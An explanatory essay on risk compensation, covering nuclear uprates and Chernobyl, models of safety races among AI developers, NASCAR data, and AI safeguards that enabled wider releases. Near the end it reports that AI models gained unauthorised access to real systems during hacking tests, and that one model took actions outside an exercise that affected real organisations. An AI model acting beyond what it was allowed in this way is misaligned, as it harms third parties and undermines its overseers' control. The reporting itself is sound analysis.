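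Texas Utilities Electric wanted to use such a meter to run its Comanche Peak plant at about 1% more power without redoing the cooling analysis, according to an NRC staff paper (1998). The meter would cut the uncertainty in power to about 1% or less. The NRC granted an exemption in 1999, and the second reactor's licence then changed as follows.

| Date | Licensed heat output (MW) | Margin for measurement error | Power assumed in the accident analysis (MW) |
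|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exemption | 3,411 | 2% | 3,479 |
| September 1999 | 3,445 | 1% | 3,479 |
| October 2001 | 3,458 | 0.6% | 3,479 |

The worst case in the analysis is the same in every row, just as the limit on collision risk stays the same when aircraft fly closer together. But the reactor now normally runs closer to that worst case. The industry's trade association argued that safety had improved, because a plant with a better meter is less likely to exceed the power assumed in its analysis. The NRC did not accept that a plant that also raised its power would necessarily be safer. It said the overall margin might shrink, though probably only slightly.

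The NRC's figures support "slightly". It estimated that 1% more power would make the metal tubes around the fuel about 15°F (8°C) hotter in an accident, while experiments suggested that the required calculation overstated their temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. Still, the only comments it received on the change came from four utilities, their trade association and the company that made Comanche Peak's meter, and all were in favour.

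The 2000 rule let any owner who could justify a measurement error below 2% use a smaller margin. Owners could use the difference for something else, such as less demanding requirements for emergency pumps, but dozens chose more power. A plant whose meter stopped working would then have to go back to the old measurement and perhaps reduce its power. In January 2004 the NRC approved an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 MW for the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, but the supplier then found that the plant's ultrasonic meter might be too inaccurate to justify it. The owner asked for the old limit back before using the new one, according to the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*.

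### Eight gigawatts from existing plants

An increase in a reactor's licensed power is called an uprate. The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* divides uprates into three categories, and the smallest comes from better measurement. The figures below are from Fidlow (2026), *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, an engineering firm's report for Idaho National Laboratory.

| Category | Usual increase | What it uses | Number approved | Electricity gained (MW) |
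|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | under 2% | better flow measurement | 73 | 1,151 |
| Stretch | up to about 7% | spare capacity in the original design | 65 | 2,827 |
| Extended | up to 20% | new core designs and larger equipment | 34 | 4,064 |

The NRC approved the first of these 172 uprates in 1977, at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Together they added about 8 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of eight large reactors. The whole US nuclear fleet produces about 100 GW. Boiling water reactors gained most and now run at 114% of their original power on average, compared with about 105% for pressurised water reactors. One reason is that General Electric, which designed the boiling water reactors, wrote general guidance for uprates of up to 20%, and the NRC accepted it.

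An extended uprate needs more heat from the same volume of core. The hottest fuel sets the limit, so engineers rearrange the fuel and change its design to spread the power more evenly, which lets the cooler parts of the core produce more heat. The extra steam usually requires changes to the turbine, pumps and transformers.

We can't tell from accident records whether uprates have made nuclear power more dangerous, because no core at an American power station has melted since Three Mile Island in 1979. A reactor running at 20% more power has about 20% more decay heat after shutdown, so the same amount of cooling water boils away in about five-sixths of the time. It also holds more short-lived radioactive material that could escape. Unless owners improve other equipment too, both the chance and the harm of a severe accident go up a little. But the extra electricity mostly replaces power from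 coal and gas, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. The uprates could well have saved lives overall, even if each reactor became slightly riskier for the people living near it.

### Steam dryers at Quad Cities

In December 2001 the NRC approved a 17.8% uprate for both reactors at Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois. These are boiling water reactors, and each has a steam dryer above the core. The dryer is a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. It has no safety function, so the NRC and the plant's owner, Exelon, scrutinized it less than the safety equipment when they prepared for higher power.

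Unit 2 went to the higher power after refuelling in March 2002. In June a cover plate on its dryer broke off, and steam swept the pieces down the main steam line. Exelon fitted thicker plates with stronger welds. In May 2003 the steam was getting wet again, and the NRC (2003) began a special inspection to find out why the dryer had failed a second time. When Exelon opened the reactor, it found cracks about 90 inches (2.3 m) long and broken braces.

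Unit 1 showed the same signs that October. According to the NRC (2004), its dryer had lost a piece of metal about 9 inches long, 6.5 inches wide and half an inch thick. Exelon searched for the piece but did not find it. Marks on a pump suggested that the piece had passed through it and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. The company restarted the reactor on 29 November with the piece still missing. The following March, after about eight months at the higher power, Unit 2's dryer had cracks again, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon* (2004).

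The extra steam caused the damage. With 17.8% more power, steam leaves the reactor about 18% faster, and the force of a moving fluid grows with the square of its speed, so the dryer had to withstand about 39% more force. Vibration made the damage worse. Engineers later traced much of the vibration to steam blowing across the openings of side pipes, which made the steam lines hum like a bottle when someone blows across its neck. This effect can grow sharply above a certain steam speed, so years of smooth running at the old power were little evidence of how the plant would run at the new one.

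The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2004), a group critical of the nuclear industry, quoted Exelon blaming the industry's lack of experience with failures of this kind. UCS called the uprate an experiment. It pointed out that steam had carried at least one fragment past both valves meant to seal the steam line in an accident. A fragment stuck in one of them could have stopped it from closing.

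The NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown, and none of these failures released radiation or hurt anyone. UCS still had a point, because Exelon repaired the first reactor and returned it to the higher power before it understood the cause of the failure. The damage also reached a relief valve on Unit 1, and that valve does have a safety function. But operators noticed the wet steam each time and cut the power or shut down, so the plant's ordinary instruments gave warning of a problem that its analysis had missed.

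### More uprates by 2030

The NRC hasn't approved a stretch or extended uprate since 2017. Cheap gas and weak demand for electricity made big projects hard to justify. Demand is now rising, partly because of data centres, and the US government wants more power from existing reactors. The Federal Register's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), an order that President Trump signed that May, directs the Department of Energy to help the industry add 5 GW through uprates by 2030.

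The department's programme, launched in March 2026, is a little easier to satisfy because it also counts longer operating lives and the restart of closed plants. It aims for 5 GW by 2029, half of it by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026). In October 2026 the government said it had identified 94% of the goal, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026), but that figure counts possible projects. The department's loan would help Constellation, which now owns Exelon's former reactors, add nearly 1.1 GW at eight plants, including Quad Cities. Constellation has also signed 20-year agreements with Google and Amazon that support about the same amount of new capacity. The loan is conditional, and World Nuclear News notes that it does not commit the company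 to any particular uprate.

Fidlow estimates that American reactors could add a little over 4 GW if they raised their power as far as similar reactors already have. Reaching 5 GW therefore also requires other measures, such as restarts or more efficient turbines, which make more electricity from the same heat. Reactor makers think larger increases are possible, to about 30% above the original power for boiling water reactors and 20% for pressurised ones. Accident-tolerant fuel is one of the changes that would make this possible. Developers began working on it in earnest after Fukushima to give operators more time if cooling fails. Owners who use it to raise power will give up some of that time.

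The NRC now aims to review extended uprates in 12 months, though some past reviews took several years. Fidlow expects several dozen applications by 2030 and warns that the NRC's staff have lost experience since the last large uprates. Quad Cities is a reason for caution about the shorter schedule, although a longer review might not have found the problem there, because nobody in the industry knew to look for it. Raising power in smaller steps and measuring vibration at each one would probably protect plants better than a longer review.

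### Chernobyl

American owners raised power in reactors where the reaction tends to slow as they heat up. In the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, heating could speed the reaction up. In its design, the RBMK, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and water ran through tubes between the blocks to carry away heat. Because the graphite did the slowing, the water mainly absorbed neutrons. When more of it boiled, fewer neutrons were lost, so the reaction sped up and boiled still more water. Hotter fuel slowed the reaction enough to outweigh this at normal power, but not below about a fifth of full power, where the reactor was safe only if the rods and operators kept it under control.

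The accident began with a safety test. Staff wanted to know whether a turbine, spinning down after a power cut, could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 MW of heat, compared with 3,200 MW at full power. Power fell almost to zero during the preparations, and xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to get back to even 200 MW. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but later calculations put the number at about 8. They also blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped.

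Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water beneath it. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the rods moved down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and for the first few seconds the shutdown system added reactivity there. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in. The reactor passed the point where prompt neutrons alone could sustain the chain reaction. That point was less than 0.65% above critical, because plutonium builds up in used fuel and gives off fewer delayed neutrons than uranium. The reactor was destroyed within about ten seconds of the button press.

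Soviet officials at first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Engineers had seen control rods add reactivity at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the rods stayed as they were, and operators did not know how dangerous the rods could be. The staff at Chernobyl broke rules, and they may well have been bolder because they thought one button would stop the reactor at any time. But risk compensation explains only part of the accident, since the staff could hardly consider a danger that nobody had explained to them.

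Two workers died that night or soon after, and 28 staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness in the following months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer caused by the accident, and other estimates are much higher. Most of those people had no say in how the plant ran.

Afterwards Soviet engineers put extra absorbers in the remaining RBMK reactors, used richer fuel, changed the rods so that they no longer displaced water at the bottom, and made them drop faster. They also lowered the power limit at Ignalina from 4,800 MW of heat to 4,200, and the plant kept to that limit until Lithuania closed its last reactor in 2009.

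## When a safety gain is kept and when it is offset

After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers reduced the Ignalina nuclear plant's power output to make it safer. Operators rarely accept lower performance for more safety. In most of the seven cases, they used a safety device to do more, but total harm rose in some of those cases and fell in others.

| Case | Who chose the risk | Who bore it | What limited further performance | Who enforced a limit | Accident rate and total harm |
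|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway air brakes | Railway companies | Train crews, passengers, people beside the line | Rails, engine power, the braking delay in long trains | The 1893 law required brakes but did not limit train length | Brakemen's risk probably fell; effect on total deaths unknown |
| Car brakes | Drivers | Drivers, passengers, pedestrians | Traffic, speed limits, drivers' own caution | Police, loosely | ABS: 6% fewer crashes, about as many deaths. ESC: 14% fewer fatal crashes in cars |
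| Miners' safety lamp | Mine owners | Miners, many of them children | Ventilation, and a lamp that failed in moving air | Nobody at first, inspectors later | Recorded deaths per ton fell by about 30%; recorded deaths rose by 20% |
| Instrument flying | Airlines, commanders, private pilots | Crews and passengers | Seeing the runway | Regulators for airlines; private pilots mostly decide alone | Airline passengers' risk fell about 39-fold; their total deaths fell by about 60% |
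| Marine radar | Masters and shipowners | Crews and passengers of both ships | Engine power | Courts after a collision; compulsory lanes in the Dover Strait from 1977 | Effect of radar alone unknown; Dover Strait collisions later fell by nearly three-quarters |
| Closer spacing and long twin-engine flights | Regulators and airlines | Crews and passengers | Risk limits fixed in advance | Regulators | Collision risk within the limit in Asia and just over it in the Pacific; too few accidents to count |
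| Reactor power increases | Plant owners | Staff and neighbours | Heat in the fuel, vibration in the steam system | The NRC, through each licence | No visible change in the US; Chernobyl was a disaster |

The devices mostly lowered the accident rate. Miners and airline passengers fared differently because coal output grew faster than the risk per ton fell, while air traffic grew more slowly than the risk to each passenger fell.

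People's willingness to risk other people's lives can explain only some of the bad results. It fits the mine owners, but ships' masters kept up speed in fog with themselves on board, and aviation regulators, who bear none of the risk, were the most careful of all. Enforced limits go with better results in the table, but airlines also had less to gain from taking risks than mine owners did, and the economic explanation depends on that difference in gain.

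### One developer with no rivals

The economist Phil Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, worked through a simple case in which a single developer decides how far to push a dangerous system. He uses AI as his example but does not claim to know how strong the effect is there. C stands for the system's capability, or how widely the developer deploys it, and S for the safety work other people have already done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

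P = e^(−C/S).

With C at zero there is no danger. Raising C lowers the chance of survival, and it does so more slowly when S is large. If there is a catastrophe the developer gets nothing. If there isn't, the developer gets C + k, where k is the value of not deploying at all. A positive k means that life without the system is better than a catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case. The expected payoff is

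P × (C + k).

One more unit of C raises the C + k part by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers P by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps pushing until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. So for any S above k,

C = S − k and P = e^(k/S − 1).

If S is below k, the developer doesn't deploy and nobody is in danger. In the table, k is 1. The last two columns add a cap, discussed below.

| Safety work S | C chosen, no cap | Survival | C chosen, cap of 3 | Survival |
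|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without a cap, any additional safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If S doubled from 2 to 4 and the developer kept C at 1, the chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78%. Instead the developer triples C, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. In Evans's notation f is about −1.8, which means the response cancels the whole gain and then lowers survival by about 80% of that amount.

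The developer hasn't made a mistake, since the expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. But people who share the danger and not the benefit are less likely to survive. This is the same external harm as in the earlier cases, and here the safety work increases it.

Trammell explains the result as a change in price. The developer wants both capability and survival and has to trade one for the other. Safety work reduces how much survival the developer gives up for each unit of capability, so the developer chooses more capability, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls. Whether survival also rises depends on k. If k is zero, survival stays at 37% whatever S is. Safety work reliably raises survival only when k is negative, which describes a reckless developer who thinks life without the system is worse than a catastrophe.

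How suddenly survival falls depends on the formula. Under P = S/(C + S), which Trammell also mentions, the developer's payoff keeps rising with C once S is above k, so the developer raises C straight to whatever cap exists. With k at 1 and a cap of 3, survival drops from 100% to about 25% as soon as deployment becomes worthwhile, then climbs to 57% at S = 4 and 80% at S = 12.

A developer can also be wrong about S. If S is 2 but the developer believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they really have, it chooses C = 3 instead of 1, and survival is 22% instead of 61%. Trammell points out that misjudgement can also work the other way, because people who underrate a safety measure will not take much advantage of it.

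### Why flying got safer in the end

The alarming result depends on C having no upper limit, so that more capability is always worth having. Usually there is a limit, called the performance boundary, beyond which further gains are not feasible or not worth pursuing, whatever the risk. In the table's last two columns, the boundary is at C = 3. The developer reaches it when S is 4, and from then on all further safety work increases the chance of survival. That chance therefore falls at first and then recovers.

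Trammell's example is aviation. If airliners crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements brought more deaths because they persuaded people to fly. Later ones greatly lowered the risk of each flight, and by then there was little left to gain by being careless. An airline that ignored safety could offer slightly cheaper tickets and save its passengers a few minutes of safety video.

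The fall in airline deaths since 1970 fits the right-hand side of the U. In the model, danger is C divided by S, and passenger numbers, which can stand for C, grew more slowly than safety improved. In Trammell's version without a cap, C would have grown at least as fast as S. C presumably grew more slowly because demand for flights is limited and planes, fuel and crews cost money.

Real limits are softer than a cap of exactly 3. The benefits of going further usually shrink gradually, and Trammell expects that even in flying, a 1% improvement in safety would lead to slightly more carelessness or slightly more miles. He also thinks the offset is usually incomplete in practice, partly because people take time to adjust to a safer system and benefit from the added safety until they do.

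### Adding a rival

A firm gains from being ahead of its competitors, which changes how it uses a safety improvement. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore this with a model that starts from a curve showing the highest level of safety a firm can have at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve. The firm can then keep the same performance and be safer, or move along the new curve to higher performance and more risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool, competition can push firms so far along the curve that they lose the entire safety gain.

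Combining Trammell's formula with a contest shows how the whole safety gain can vanish. Suppose two firms choose capabilities c₁ and c₂. Each firm's chance of winning a fixed prize is its share of total capability, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−(c₁ + c₂)/S). When both firms are at c, a small increase in one firm's capability raises its chance of winning by a proportion 1/(2c) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. These effects balance at c = S/2, so total capability equals S and the chance of survival is about 37%, however large S is.

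If safety work doubles, both firms double their capability, so the chance of survival stays the same and neither firm gains on the other. Unlike Trammell's single developer, they don't profit from the extra safety work, because the prize is no bigger. Adding a third firm lowers the chance of survival to 14%. If each firm also values surviving a race it loses as much as it values the prize, the chance of survival is 72%, but safety work still doesn't change it.

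Safety gains stop being fully offset once both firms reach the performance boundary. If neither firm can usefully go beyond c = 3, they both reach it when S is 6. Survival then rises to 61% at S = 12 and 78% at S = 24. Below S = 6, safety work has no benefit that anyone outside the firms would notice. A researcher who saw no benefit from several modest improvements might conclude that safety work is useless just before it began to raise survival.

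Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when firms are not safety-conscious. Such firms are already going as fast as they can, so they can't offset the gain by speeding up, as more cautious firms could. The group adds that safety research might also raise that speed limit, in which case even reckless firms would offset some of the gain.

According to Modeling Cooperation, a safety improvement increases total risk in this model only if it works at every level of performance, including the most dangerous, and the chance of winning depends on performance through one particular kind of formula. The group thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice.

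Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rival states, found an increase in risk more readily. In their model, a state can wait until it understands a technology better, or deploy it now and risk a disaster that hurts both sides. Making the technology safer can lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version than it would otherwise have chosen. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements only reduce the risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies, because they were already willing to risk a disaster.

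The difference between the two results seems to depend on whether anyone is holding back. Trammell's developer and Stafford's states can choose not to deploy, and safety work can lead them to deploy. Firms already racing at full speed no longer have that choice.

Cheaper inputs raise a similar problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled firms that divide their computing power between performance and safety, where safety gets harder to achieve as performance rises. For identical firms, whether cheaper computing makes the race safer depends on what happens when a firm scales up both uses of computing together.

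Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a firm spends on them. If a 1% rise in performance makes the system 0.5% less safe, doubling all spending makes it about 19% safer. If the same rise makes it 1.5% less safe, doubling makes it about 16% less safe. At 1%, doubling leaves safety unchanged. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate this effect for real AI systems, so we would have to measure it to predict whether more spending would make them safer.

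Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares using more computing power for safety with limiting speed, in a scenario where three labs race and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance to 54%. A shared limit on the computing power labs put into capability research lowers it to 4%. Gan took the 75% from someone else's scenario and assumed several of the other inputs, so the percentages are not forecasts. The gap is still large, and it arises because the safety requirement leaves labs free to choose their speed.

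### Stock cars

Racing is a good place to look for a large offset because drivers gain directly from speed and race within a few feet of each other. Racing data also avoid many of the problems that made road data hard to interpret. NASCAR, which runs the main American stock-car series, requires safety equipment, so careful drivers can't choose to have more of it. The drivers are all skilled, the cars are similar, and the races are mostly in dry weather.

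Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR accident records to test whether drivers respond to safer cars by driving more recklessly. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) says the data covered 1972 to 1993 and quotes the main estimate that cars 10% safer lead to about 2% more reckless driving. Sobel and Nesbit also found that five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, had more accidents as the cars got safer, so bolder newcomers alone don't explain the result.

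The response is clear but not large. If accidents rise in proportion to reckless driving, a 10% fall in the chance of injury per accident and a 2% rise in accidents leave about 8% fewer injuries, so drivers keep roughly four-fifths of the gain. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel said total injuries would fall, so the headline is misleading, at least about the drivers. He called the result "a win-win situation" because fans enjoy a crash.

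Later experience is roughly consistent with this. After Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona in 2001, NASCAR padded the track walls and strengthened the seats. Five years after his death, ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents had increased, but injuries had fallen and nobody had died in competition in 3,000 crashes. As of 2020, no driver had died on track in the three national series since Earnhardt, according to Building Speed's *Is Stockcar Racing the Safest Form of Motorsports?* (2020). Deaths in those series had been fairly steady from decade to decade until 2001.

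Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major new NASCAR safety rule and found strong evidence of more accidents and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Their data cover the years when NASCAR introduced the HANS device, which holds the driver's head and neck in a crash, according to *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). The device does not protect spectators or pit crews. Peltzman expected safer cars to put other people at more risk on ordinary roads too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

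NASCAR itself then used some of the safety gain. ABC News' *The New NASCAR* (2010) describes how the organisation loosened its driving rules for the 2010 season in the hope of winning back fans. Both the drivers' own caution and the organisers' limits on contact had always held drivers back.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. The study found a bigger response for the chance of dying in a given accident alone. Perhaps drivers paid more attention to death than to injury because many of them were killed in that decade.

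Trammell thinks racing drivers offset more of a safety gain than ordinary drivers because a little more speed can win a race, so they are far from the point where further risk is useless. That is a good reason to expect some offset, but it doesn't explain why NASCAR drivers used up only about a fifth of the gain, when people in his model without a cap use up all of it or more. They probably held back because a crash loses them the race and may also injure them. Padded walls make injuries less severe but don't reduce the loss from a wrecked car. In Trammell's model, S reduces every downside of going further, which few real devices do.

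### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a situation closer than stock-car racing to firms choosing how carefully to develop a technology. They recruited 338 people online to play a race in pairs, with each player acting as a company and choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's money.

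Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing all earnings from the game. If every choice had been unsafe, the probability of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If half had been unsafe, the probability was half as high. A company that lost the race faced no such risk.

The experimenters preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was nowhere near significant. A test of general appetite for risk, taken before the race, didn't predict people's choices either. People in every group often chose unsafe development.

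The rules may explain why. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose the safe option, they tie and get 59 units each. If one player makes a single unsafe choice and the rival doesn't respond, that player wins by half a step and collects about 110 units. The risk of losing them is 10% in the 90% group and just under 7% in the 60% group, so the expected payoff is about 99 or 103 units, both far more than 59. The two risk levels looked very different but had little effect on whether a player should make one unsafe choice.

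Fernández Domingos and Han found that when players in a race were level and had just chosen the safe option, their odds of choosing the unsafe option next were nearly twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. This effect held across their analyses.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If the player had just made an unsafe choice, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. The experimenters warn that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that came before it. Still, Stafford and colleagues' model would lead us to expect people to cut corners when they are behind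 but close enough to catch up.

The experiment is weak evidence against a strong risk compensation effect. Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% is much like giving the players a safety device, but they did not choose the unsafe option noticeably more often. With only two speeds to choose from and a large prize, many may already have been close to the performance boundary. The risk also fell only on the player who took it. The prospect of harming the rival and bystanders as well might have made players more careful, or might have made little difference to those afraid of losing.

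### Which of the seven cases fit

The miners' lamp is the best historical match for the falling side of Trammell's curve. Before the lamp, a lot of valuable coal lay beyond the owners' operating limit. The owners weren't risking their own lives, but an explosion could wreck an expensive pit, which is presumably why they held back. The lamp made the danger to the pit acceptable. The match is imperfect because demand for coal and the use of steam engines were growing anyway, so some of the extra output would have come without the lamp.

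The effect of a safety device depends a lot on how people behaved before they had it, as radar shows. If the engineer who crossed the Atlantic 200 times was right, liners already ran at full speed in fog, so radar could only make them safer, however reckless their masters were. Cargo ships that used to slow down in fog could speed up once they had radar, though nobody seems to have recorded whether they did.

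Airlines and private pilots use similar instruments but get different safety results because their incentives and rules differ. An airline gains little from landing in weather below its approved limits and isn't allowed to. A private pilot with a new cockpit screen can make trips that were previously out of reach, in worse weather, and light aircraft with screens turned out no safer than those with dials.

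With closer aircraft spacing and nuclear uprates, by contrast, the offset is deliberate. Airlines may use any safety beyond the target level to fly more traffic, and Comanche Peak's owner used the gain from a better meter to produce more power. The rules allow operators to use the whole gain this way, but the regulator sets a limit and a way to detect when someone has passed it.

Anti-lock brakes are a worse fit. The Munich taxi drivers seem to have offset the whole benefit of the brakes, but the extra crashes in America may be due more to unfamiliarity with the system than to bolder driving. Electronic stability control fits Trammell's point about misjudgement better, since drivers rarely notice it working.

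It is hard to say whether railways have kept their safety gains or offset them. Companies have had an incentive for over a century to offset the gains by running longer trains, which has always saved money. But brakes explain only a little of the early growth in train weight, and the recent rise in train-handling derailments may have other causes.

The models don't cover people who had no real choice. The army pilots of 1934 flew the mail under orders, and nobody had told the Chernobyl operators what their emergency button could do. In Trammell's model, even a developer who overrates S has some S.

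## AI safeguards that opened the way to wider deployment

An AI safeguard is a measure that makes harmful behaviour by a model, or misuse of it, less likely or less damaging. Developers often announce new safeguards and bolder releases together, so their documents are the best record of whether one led to the other. Those documents probably overstate how much the safeguard mattered, because a company explaining a launch has more reason to credit its safety work than to mention revenue or a rival's product.

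### Training on human feedback

In June 2020 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, began offering access to GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text a user typed, whether polite or insulting. OpenAI admitted developers gradually from a waiting list.

OpenAI then trained its models on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the company adjusts the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list and said, more plainly than most developers have, that progress on safety had made the wider access possible. The improvements it listed included models that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful content.

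A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public after giving it the same kind of training. OpenAI credited the method with large reductions in harmful and untruthful answers, but did not say that the release depended on them. That month Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific text without such training, after three days of complaints that it produced confident-sounding falsehoods. The comparison is weak because ChatGPT produced them too.

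Feedback training improved both safety and usefulness, so their effects on deployment are hard to separate. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Such a large gain in usefulness would have led to a product even without any gain in safety.

Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, is a better test case. It had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it for research. In March 2023 it said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was already training models on human feedback in 2022, so its competitors' releases explain the timing better than any new safeguard does.

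### Stronger models under stronger rules

Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds of ability beyond which a model needs stronger protection. One threshold concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under its third level of protection, ASL-3. Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

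In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic presented this as a precaution. It said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, which it had started preparing because it expected stronger models. But the policy also requires them whenever the company has not yet established that a model is far enough below the threshold. Under that wording, Anthropic could either release Opus 4 with the protections or wait for better evidence. The filters were in effect a condition of releasing the model that month, which makes this one of the clearest cases in AI of a safety device that allowed a release.

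Anthropic promoted Opus 4 largely for its skill at writing software, and the release had little to do with weapons. Revenue and competition explain why Anthropic wanted to release the model. The filters let it sell the model while following its own rule, and they required only a moderate amount of extra computing.

Nobody outside the company would have enforced that rule. A critic pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, that the United States had no binding regulations on the most advanced AI systems and that such policies were voluntary. If the filters had not been ready, Anthropic might have delayed Opus 4 or rewritten the policy, whereas an airline can't rewrite the FAA's limit on engine shutdowns. By August 2026, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons,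 according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

The filters also did not cover all use of the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, so their chats were probably less dangerous than 133 million chats with the public would have been. Anthropic also deliberately exempts some users from the filters' restrictions. Even so, the company had relied on the filters to justify releasing its models, and it took eleven months to apply them to the contractors' chats.

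OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar thresholds. OpenAI may release a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High model in biology. Like Anthropic, it said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

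### Who may use the models that hack best

Companies treated hacking ability differently because defending computer systems takes much the same skills as attacking them. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, and started a program that gave defenders freer use of its models once they verified their identity.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release with classifiers, which are automatic checks that block prohibited uses such as writing malware. These safeguards allowed it to offer a powerful model to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners without the cyber safeguards because it had chosen who would use the model. It did this partly so that they could do defensive work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

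In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another in August. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic recounts in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

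The cyber safeguards were deliberately turned off in all these tests, so the incidents were not failures of the safeguards that protect the public. They do suggest that a general release depends heavily on those safeguards, if the released models would behave at all similarly. They also show that trusting the partner is not enough when the model may do something the partner did not ask for. Afterwards, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a common set of precautions, and began writing similar ones for partners using Mythos 5.

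### Coding agents that ask less often

A coding agent is a model that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. One bad command can delete a database or publish private code, so Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked permission before nearly every change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxes, which confine the agent to chosen folders and approved internet addresses. Anthropic said sandboxes would make users more secure and let Claude work more autonomously. It reported 84% fewer permission prompts in its own use.

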